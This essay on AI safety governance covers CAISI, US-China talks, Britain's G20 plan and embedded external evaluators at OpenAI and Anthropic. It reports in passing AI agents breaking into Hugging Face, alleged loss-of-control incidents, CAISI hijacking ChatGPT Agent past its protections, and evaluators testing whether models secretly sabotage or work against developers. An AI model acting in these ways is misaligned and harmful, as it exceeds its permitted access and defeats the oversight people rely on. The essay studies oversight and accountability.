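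In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His reason, in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Wired had already reported that staff had been told to prioritise reducing ideological bias in the systems they tested, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. Lutnick's statement cites no new scientific finding, and the change of name again looks like domestic politics.

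The institute kept much of its work when it was renamed CAISI. It would still write guidelines, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for abilities that threaten national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies on AI policy, read the new mandate as a sign that the administration thought innovation and security had to go together. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The institute's practices outlasted the government that set it up, which is roughly what Haas would expect if experts had built those practices into an institution.

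Lutnick did narrow the subject, though, by telling CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control isn't among his examples. Nobody can demonstrate a danger that only a much more capable model would pose, so anyone who applies the word "demonstrable" strictly is also taking a side in the researchers' argument about whether we can learn about future AI by reasoning ahead of the evidence. This may be the closest the American record comes to a real disagreement about risk, but the commerce department seems unlikely to have reached its position by weighing the scientific arguments.

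Under the last item of its mandate, CAISI is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help ensure US dominance of international AI standards. The obvious explanation is commercial advantage. A presentation from NIST (2026) lists CAISI's focus areas in similar terms, including shaping the international environment so that people abroad adopt American AI. The mandate changed little when the institute was renamed for the second time in autumn 2026. The text on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* mostly substitutes "SI" for "AI".

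In April 2026 the institute hired and fired a director within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its assessments of models, although it has since issued draft guidance on uplift studies. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's. Two former officials told the news agency that the institute's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will politicise the institute's findings, while others hope that it will bring more prominence and money. Haas's theory requires experts to have access to decision makers, but experts who gain access by giving up their independence may only repeat what the decision makers already believe.

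### The United States and the international scientific bodies

The US government has also stepped back from international efforts to summarise the science. It nominated an expert to the panel for the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* but isn't on the list of nominators for the 2026 edition. The list includes no explanation. American scientists still contributed, so the government and the country's experts evidently made different choices about taking part.

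The split over the UN's scientific panel on AI was more public. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, who include two American researchers. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role.

Later that month, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI because bureaucracies and central control would hold back AI adoption, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He also complained that international forums were spreading fear and focusing too much on risks. *Washington odmieta globálne riadenie umelej inteligencie, varuje pred „byrokratickou kontrolou“*, from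 the Slovak news agency SITA, adds that he welcomed the change in the summits' title from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact".

Disagreement about the evidence can't explain the vote, because the panel didn't issue its first report until July. The objection was to who would speak and with what authority. Kratsios's complaint about fear suggests that he thinks others exaggerate the dangers, but someone with that view could have supported the panel to correct the exaggeration. A better explanation, which combines commercial advantage with domestic politics, is unwillingness to give the UN any power over an industry that American companies lead.

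In June the US government offered other countries an alternative, the Declaration on AI Opportunity. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said governments should approach AI through opportunity instead of restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

### China's worries and China's tests

Although China isn't in the Network, its official position partly resembles the views of Western safety researchers. In September 2026 the Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates their classification of risks and recommends safeguards. A day later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called on countries to keep AI from "getting out of control" and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).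 The previous version of the framework, from 2025, already covered loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons.

China's compulsory tests mostly cover other risks. Companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment. A national standards committee published technical requirements for this assessment in 2024, with a list of 31 risks. The list starts with content that violates "core socialist values" and also includes discrimination, commercial offences and violations of people's rights. A developer needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It had to draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

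| | Must developers test their models? | What the tests mainly look for |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, for generative AI services open to the public | Forbidden political content, discrimination, violations of privacy and other rights |
| European Union | Yes, for the most capable general-purpose models | Large-scale risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| United States | Not under federal law | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, flaws in foreign models |
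| United Kingdom | No | Hacking, biological and chemical misuse, loss of control |

Western testers would find the Chinese methods familiar, including the random sampling and the check for excessive refusals. The most important difference in method is that the Chinese committee set a pass mark, while the Network's members left the interpretation of results out of their guidance. The committee's rule makes no allowance for chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, and a model whose true rate was exactly 90% would fail nearly half the time.

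A real disagreement about risk explains the difference in content fairly well. The Chinese government treats political speech as a danger that developers must control, and Western governments mostly don't. This conflict is between governments' values and needn't reflect any difference between Chinese and Western scientists. The two sides' tests also overlap more than they appear to in the table, since one of the Network's joint tests covered privacy and crime. For Haas's theory, the most striking gap is between China's framework and its compulsory tests. Researchers' beliefs about loss of control have reached official Chinese documents, but they had little effect on what the 2024 requirements made developers measure.

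China is probably absent from the Network because of security concerns and its rivalry with the United States. CAISI's mandate includes searching adversaries' models for back doors, and it recently assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its staff could hardly do this work and also treat Chinese testers as ordinary colleagues. A thorough joint test would also show each side how to get around the other's safeguards and how good the other's models are at hacking. Experts in both countries could agree that such models are dangerous, and that belief would itself give their governments a reason to keep the results secret.

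The two governments also prefer different forums. China wants the UN to take the main role, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *China says nations free to choose AI models* (Sajid, 2026) cites reports that Washington would warn signatories of an American statement on AI opportunity not to join initiatives it considered incompatible. A Chinese spokesman replied that China opposed forcing countries to take sides. A small country's choice of forum will probably depend more on trade and security than on what its scientists believe.

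### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have nevertheless begun to talk about AI risks. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little else followed until Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May 2026. They agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries wanted to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

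The leaders met again at the White House in September and set up the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, with a channel for communicating about incidents. Bessent suggested that later talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the talks the China-US AI Dialogue in *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). The two sides don't yet share a name for their talks, even though shared vocabulary is the lowest of the six degrees of agreement.

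Washington agreed to this dialogue with China in the same week that it was reportedly keeping new models from Britain's AISI. Talking about tests is a much smaller concession than handing over a model, so the two decisions don't show that Washington trusted China more than Britain. But how much each country's testers had in common with their American colleagues would have been a poor predictor of American behaviour that week.

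On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The leaders then met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump told other Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management, and that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). By early December, the two governments had agreed on a way to warn each other and planned to compare methods, but had not announced a joint test or a common standard.

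Security interests explain these talks well. Neither government wants terrorists to have a model that can design a virus, whatever it thinks of the other. The subjects of the talks also fit the earlier expectation that agreement will come sooner on dangers that worry several camps of researchers. Experts may have helped by showing that models could do such things. But rival powers have made similar arrangements after a scare without much help from an expert community. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

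### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wanted its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which they would sign at a summit the following November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

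- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham comes close to a case missing from the Network's record, a minister who changed position after hearing from experts. He based his warning on a letter from AISI, which had told him that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to oversee and control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI described itself as "highly uncertain" about this and said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The week before, a cyberattack had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry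 to take services offline. The case contains most of Haas's chain: a crisis, an official who doesn't fully understand the problem, and experts in government posts who interpret it for him.

The order of events weakens this interpretation. Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency and seek common global standards, so the November letter can't have given him the idea. It may have increased his sense of urgency and his concern about control, but domestic politics may have done the same. Commentators in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* describe AI as a largely peripheral issue for him when he took office in July. One thought Downing Street needed to show it had the problem under control, while another credited the cyberattack and the letter together.

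In the United States, Trump had also seen a series of alarming incidents that year, including hacks by OpenAI's agents, but he concluded that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Shared shocks therefore can't explain why he and Burnham came to such different views. The difference might come from Britain's much better funded institute, or from commercial interest, because most of the companies that strict rules would slow down are American.

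This leaves Britain in roughly the position of state A in the earlier game, whose experts had persuaded only their own government. In September all G20 members, including Britain and China, also backed a quite different approach in the Carolina Principles, an American proposal that governments regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it. Lutnick called getting everyone to agree an "enormous amount of work", according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The principles aren't binding, which helps explain how governments with such different views of AI could all accept them.

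Burnham's plan has some chance, because Washington has already accepted weaker versions of parts of it. Leading developers signed voluntary commitments at the White House that cover independent external audits, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Trump's task force wants reports of security incidents, and Trump has agreed to exchange warnings with Xi. In Sebenius's terms, a voluntary compact on incident reporting and independent testing could fall within the zone of possible agreement, but one that let foreign testers delay an American model almost certainly wouldn't. AISI is due to publish details of its proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, where Trump will ask them to adopt the Carolina Principles.

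## How does working for a developer affect what experts say and whether they are believed?

Working for a developer gives experts better information about AI but makes others less inclined to believe them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which should make their safety claims easier to believe. But the companies chose the evaluators, and OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information.

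Working for a developer can affect experts in five ways. The developer chooses whom to hire, so its staff may have shared its outlook before they joined. They may also come to believe what is convenient for the company. The company controls what they publish and lets them see models and data that outsiders can't. Working there also affects how much officials trust them.

Access strengthens experts' influence, while secrecy and distrust weaken it, because officials can't act on a finding they never hear or don't believe. Hiring and changes of belief could have either effect. They might make one company's experts more cohesive, which Cross would expect to increase their influence, but they could also split the wider community into one group per employer.

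### Drug trials and CFCs

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined earlier comparisons of company-sponsored and independent research, covering thousands of drug and medical device studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to conclude in its favour. If the conclusions of 50 in 100 independent studies favoured a product, we would expect about 67 in 100 sponsored ones to do so.

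The sponsored studies passed the standard quality checks about as often as the others. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. So the usual checks seem to miss the cause. A company might compare its drug with a weak alternative, for example, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. It may also be good at guessing which drugs are worth testing. Similarly, a developer could follow all of the Network's advice on running a benchmark and still make its model look better by choosing a benchmark that favors it.

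Readers may discount whatever companies publish. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, randomly varying each trial's quality and stated funder. Among the 269 who replied, the odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the stated funder was a company as when it was the US National Institutes of Health. The doctors preferred rigorous trials, but they marked down rigorous company trials about as heavily as weak ones. Officials reading a developer's test results might be more or less suspicious than these doctors, but good methods alone probably won't stop them from discounting the results because of who paid.

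In the ozone case, working for a polluter seems to have made at least one expert more influential. Haas's remark that corporate atmospheric scientists stuck to their findings fits what happened at DuPont in March 1988. Early that month, the company's chairman told US senators that the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts in CFCs. A NASA-led panel of more than 100 scientists then reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont, had taken part in the panel's work, and within ten days the company said it would stop making CFCs. Executives could hardly dismiss the finding as an environmentalist's exaggeration when their own employee could explain it to them. DuPont also had substitutes in development, which made the finding easier to accept.

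Industry engineers were useful after the treaty too. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Parson, 2003) and *Ozone Connections* (Canan and Reichman, 2002) describe how these engineers served on the Montreal Protocol's technical panels and helped find ways to do without CFCs. They knew things a university chemist would not have known, such as how an electronics factory cleaned its circuit boards. But many of these engineers worked for companies that bought CFCs rather than made them, and a buyer loses little if a substitute works, whereas experts at AI developers work for the companies that make the AI systems.

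### Good news and bad news

A biased expert can be more believable than a neutral one when she reports something her employer won't like. Suppose an official thinks a new model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and can ask either an independent tester or one who works for the developer.

| | Reports "safe" if the model is safe | Reports "safe" if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tester | 90% | 20% |
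| Developer's tester | 95% | 40% |

If the independent tester reports that the model is safe, the chance that it is safe rises from 50% to 82% (0.9 ÷ 1.1). The same report from the developer's tester raises it only to 70% (0.95 ÷ 1.35), because that tester misses more dangers. But the developer's tester also gives fewer false alarms, so when that tester reports danger, the chance of danger is 92% (0.6 ÷ 0.65), compared with 89% (0.8 ÷ 0.9) when the independent tester does.

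This assumes that alarms hurt the developer, as they hurt DuPont, but alarms about AI don't always do so. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to control the results. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), some critics suspected that leading companies which had lost ground wanted regulation to change the rules in their favour. If a developer's tester also raised the alarm about 30% of safe models, her alarm would raise the probability that a model is dangerous only to 67% (0.6 ÷ 0.9).

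Officials therefore have more reason to believe a company that admits a serious fault in a product already on sale than one that says future AI could be dangerous. Admitting the fault is expensive, whereas warning about future AI costs the company little and might even impress investors.

### Who works for developers, and what do they believe?

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The 2020 figure includes those who joined companies that only use AI, and it predates the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to how many now work for the few leading developers.

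Safety researchers at developers are harder to count, but they are probably a small minority of the staff. *Pacing the Frontier* eventually had 1,386 signatories. Jasmine Wang, one of them, guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at the leading developers, which implies a total of about 14,000 to 17,000. Even if all of the roughly 1,100 full-time safety workers in the 2025 count had worked for these companies, they would have been at most about 8% of the staff. The comparison is crude because the staff total is based on a guess, and the count of safety workers is a year older and used a narrow definition.

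Employees could share their employer's beliefs largely because it hired people who already held them, rather than because they adopted those beliefs on the job. Anthropic began with a group of safety staff who had left OpenAI, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Its early employees were presumably worried about AI before they joined. John Schulman led OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved to another rival, Thinking Machines, the following February. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* as Thinking Machines' chief scientist. His concern has lasted through two changes of employer, so it probably doesn't depend on any one of them, although he could also choose employers who didn't mind it.

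To tell whether companies change their employees' beliefs or hire people who already hold them, a researcher would need to survey the same people before they join a company and again a few years later. The large surveys of AI researchers weren't designed to do this. Field found that people in industry were the group most sceptical of catastrophic risks. This counts against the idea that companies teach their staff to fear AI, but it can't show whether working at a company makes people less worried.

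Employers also influence which questions experts study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while attention to problems in everyday use, such as bias, declined. A company can study its own model before release without publishing anything about its customers. This focus on pre-release work may be one reason experts have more to offer governments on testing than on AI's effects in hospitals or banks.

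### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni lost their jobs at OpenAI shortly before 8 October 2026, when they made the dispute public. All three had dealt with people outside the company. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, during its investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Balesni was working with other developers on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. He and Korbak had led an influential 2025 paper on monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Balesni then worked for Apollo Research and Korbak for AISI, so both had recently been outsiders like the people they now dealt with.

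OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the information went to an outside safety organisation, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company later said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said it forgives staff's good-faith mistakes, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

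The researchers give a different account in posts reported by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking intellectual property, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

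The two sides haven't published enough to tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't described the further breach, perhaps because it usually keeps such matters private, and the researchers may not know which conversation it means. But the effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend much on who is right. Wang summed up the message to them as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Employees who can't tell what Korbak did wrong will probably avoid even some things that are allowed.

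OpenAI dismissed two researchers in 2024 over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. The company has good formal protections for people who raise concerns. In May 2024 it dropped clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company take back their stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* forbids retaliation against anyone who raises concerns in good faith. AIWI, a group that campaigns for developers to publish such policies, called the expanded version the most comprehensive at any leading AI company in its January 2026 piece *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*. But such a policy is of limited use when the company and an employee disagree about whether the employee raised a concern or gave away a secret.

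The three researchers' letter asked OpenAI to embed outside auditors as it had promised, keep its models possible to monitor, and protect open discussion between its staff and other safety researchers. It also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz, who is generally critical of OpenAI, points out that the company would have said this whether or not it was sincere. Clear rules would be better evidence of its agreement, because they would make it harder for OpenAI to dismiss someone for a conversation the rules allowed.

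Dismissal may have made the three more credible to the public, since they have suffered for their views and no longer depend on OpenAI for a salary. But they can no longer see its newest models, so what they know will soon be out of date.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Until then, evaluators had worked on much weaker terms. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early evaluations for developers as informal pilots. In July and August 2026, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a three-week trial. They agreed to publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report and to let OpenAI remove sensitive information, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in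 OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI removed.

Publication was also a difficult subject in the later negotiations. Both companies sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would leak, according to a Reuters story that NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. This was a problem for the evaluators because a trade secret can also be evidence about risk. For example, details of how a company trained a model might help a rival copy it but might also explain why the model deceives people.

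Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The METR staff have no access to customer data, legal advice or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs the company's approval to publish.

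OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Mowshowitz collected the details of their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research has six people and four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful actions. Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Goodfire will analyse how models work internally during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish what it learns.

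| Evaluator and company | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, without independently disclosing redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Nearly everything the company's risk assessors can see | Its own findings, with narrow redactions that it may criticise |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material on chemical and biological weapons for one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
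| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with confidential information removed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and approved staff | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo's terms for using what OpenAI employees say are unusual. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may remove evidence because it is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. An employee who hasn't been approved in advance can still approach Apollo, but Apollo must then tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't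 be enough* (2026). Employees may be reluctant to approach Apollo this way after the October dismissals.

Critics said this fell far short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages, where staff discuss problems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

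*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also give the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This delay is sensible when the finding is a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify when the finding is about how managers behaved, since it would protect only the company.

### What does access reveal?

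Even partial access lets evaluators learn things the public can't. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages missing from the public version, read a draft of the company's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It also read the full version of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and assessed Anthropic's reasons for the redactions (METR, 2026). A reader who distrusts Anthropic can at least learn whether an outside reviewer thought the company was hiding something important.

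Government testers also benefit from access to developers' systems. CAISI had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and later found two new flaws in it, which it first thought attackers couldn't exploit. CAISI got past the protections about half the time by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Officials who can do this don't have to take the company's word that its product is secure, but they still depend on the company to let them test it, as AISI discovered when it lost access to American models.

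Access is less valuable without enough time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in initially had two days at OpenAI, and six in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, admitted that the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident. METR's six people at Anthropic should be able to learn more, but they are far outnumbered by the thousands of people who build and sell the models.

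### Can the evaluators be independent?

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company. Expertise and independence conflict to some extent, because the people who know most about advanced AI tend to have worked for a developer or to know many people who work for one.

METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations from individuals, charities and public bodies such as AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Developers have given it free computing credits in the past. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, around seven times CAISI's annual budget, though the money may have to last several years.

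METR's social ties are harder to dismiss. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, because an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would have a conflict of interest. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

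Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes. The most important difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners. If METR published something very damaging, Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement, and METR would know this while writing. But removing an evaluator after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, and METR doesn't need Anthropic's money.

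Money is a more obvious problem with Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic is also using as an evaluator. The two companies have each committed at least a billion dollars to a joint effort on new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it would be awkward for Accenture to report that the safeguards it had helped pay for didn't work.

Governments seem to want someone other than the developer to vouch for a model, since the commitments developers signed at the White House cover external audits. OpenAI itself describes outside assessors as protection against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one hoped to find. In Britain, Burnham based his November warning on a letter from AISI, although many senior people at developers had been saying similar things since July. He may have trusted AISI more because it sells nothing, or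 because it is part of his government.

Some officials openly distrust a developer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An OpenAI employee who gives evidence on AI testing in California will now struggle to appear neutral, however careful her work is.

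### Does rivalry divide the community?

*Pacing the Frontier* is the best evidence that experts at rival companies can agree. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Meta's chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao. Employees of Microsoft and the French company Mistral also signed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter*. By the next day, OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

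Signing was therefore probably safe for employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. It may have taken more courage at Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published his opposition the same day, arguing that preaching doom and centralising control was more dangerous. Zhao's signature is the closest parallel here to the corporate scientists who stood by their findings on ozone, although he was making a judgment about the future rather than reporting measurements.

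The statement contains a causal belief in Haas's sense, that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. It is less clear that the signatories share a policy enterprise. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several who disagree. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic. Schulman would like companies to start voluntarily before the government gets involved. Going by Wang's estimate, around nine in ten employees didn't sign, though some may have agreed with the statement but disliked petitions.

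In August 2025 the rivals Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed worrying behaviour, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at choosing which instructions to follow when they conflicted, but did less well on some jailbreaking tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

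Anthropic's praise for o3 and o4-mini is quite believable because it had nothing to gain commercially from praising a competitor. Its criticism of GPT-4o deserves a little more suspicion, but OpenAI could repeat the tests and object if they were unfair. A company that knows its rival is about to publish might also soften its criticism in the hope of similar treatment. The tests covered only models that customers already had, not the unreleased ones that worry safety researchers most. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5, came out too late for Anthropic to include.

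The testers cooperated while their employers were in a dispute. Earlier that month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use, according to the Ukrainian news site Mezha. This suggests that shared notions of validity can survive some commercial pressure, at least when neither side has to reveal secrets.

Rivalry between developers does the most damage when secrets are involved. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR's team at Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees. METR is one of the few organisations with people inside two leading developers, but those people presumably can't compare notes in any detail. If Anthropic's monitoring caught a kind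 of misbehaviour that OpenAI's missed, METR might have all the evidence without any one person being able to put it together.

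## What happens when competing firms' employees write the standards?

Committees that write technical standards tend to take longer to agree when their members' employers have more money at stake. The standards they write can also suit those employers better than the public. The clearest example in AI is an international standard that treats risk as risk to an organisation. The European Commission refused to accept it as proof of compliance with EU law. But the committees need company staff, who know how AI systems work and will have to apply the standards.

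### How a committee makes a standard

Engineering societies began writing voluntary standards at the end of the 19th century, according to Yates and Murphy, who study the history of standards. Their technical committees wrote texts that firms could choose to adopt, and ISO and the IEC still work in much the same way. Each country has one member in ISO, usually its national standards organisation. Companies, universities and campaigners join the national organisation, often for a fee, and settle the country's position in a "mirror committee".

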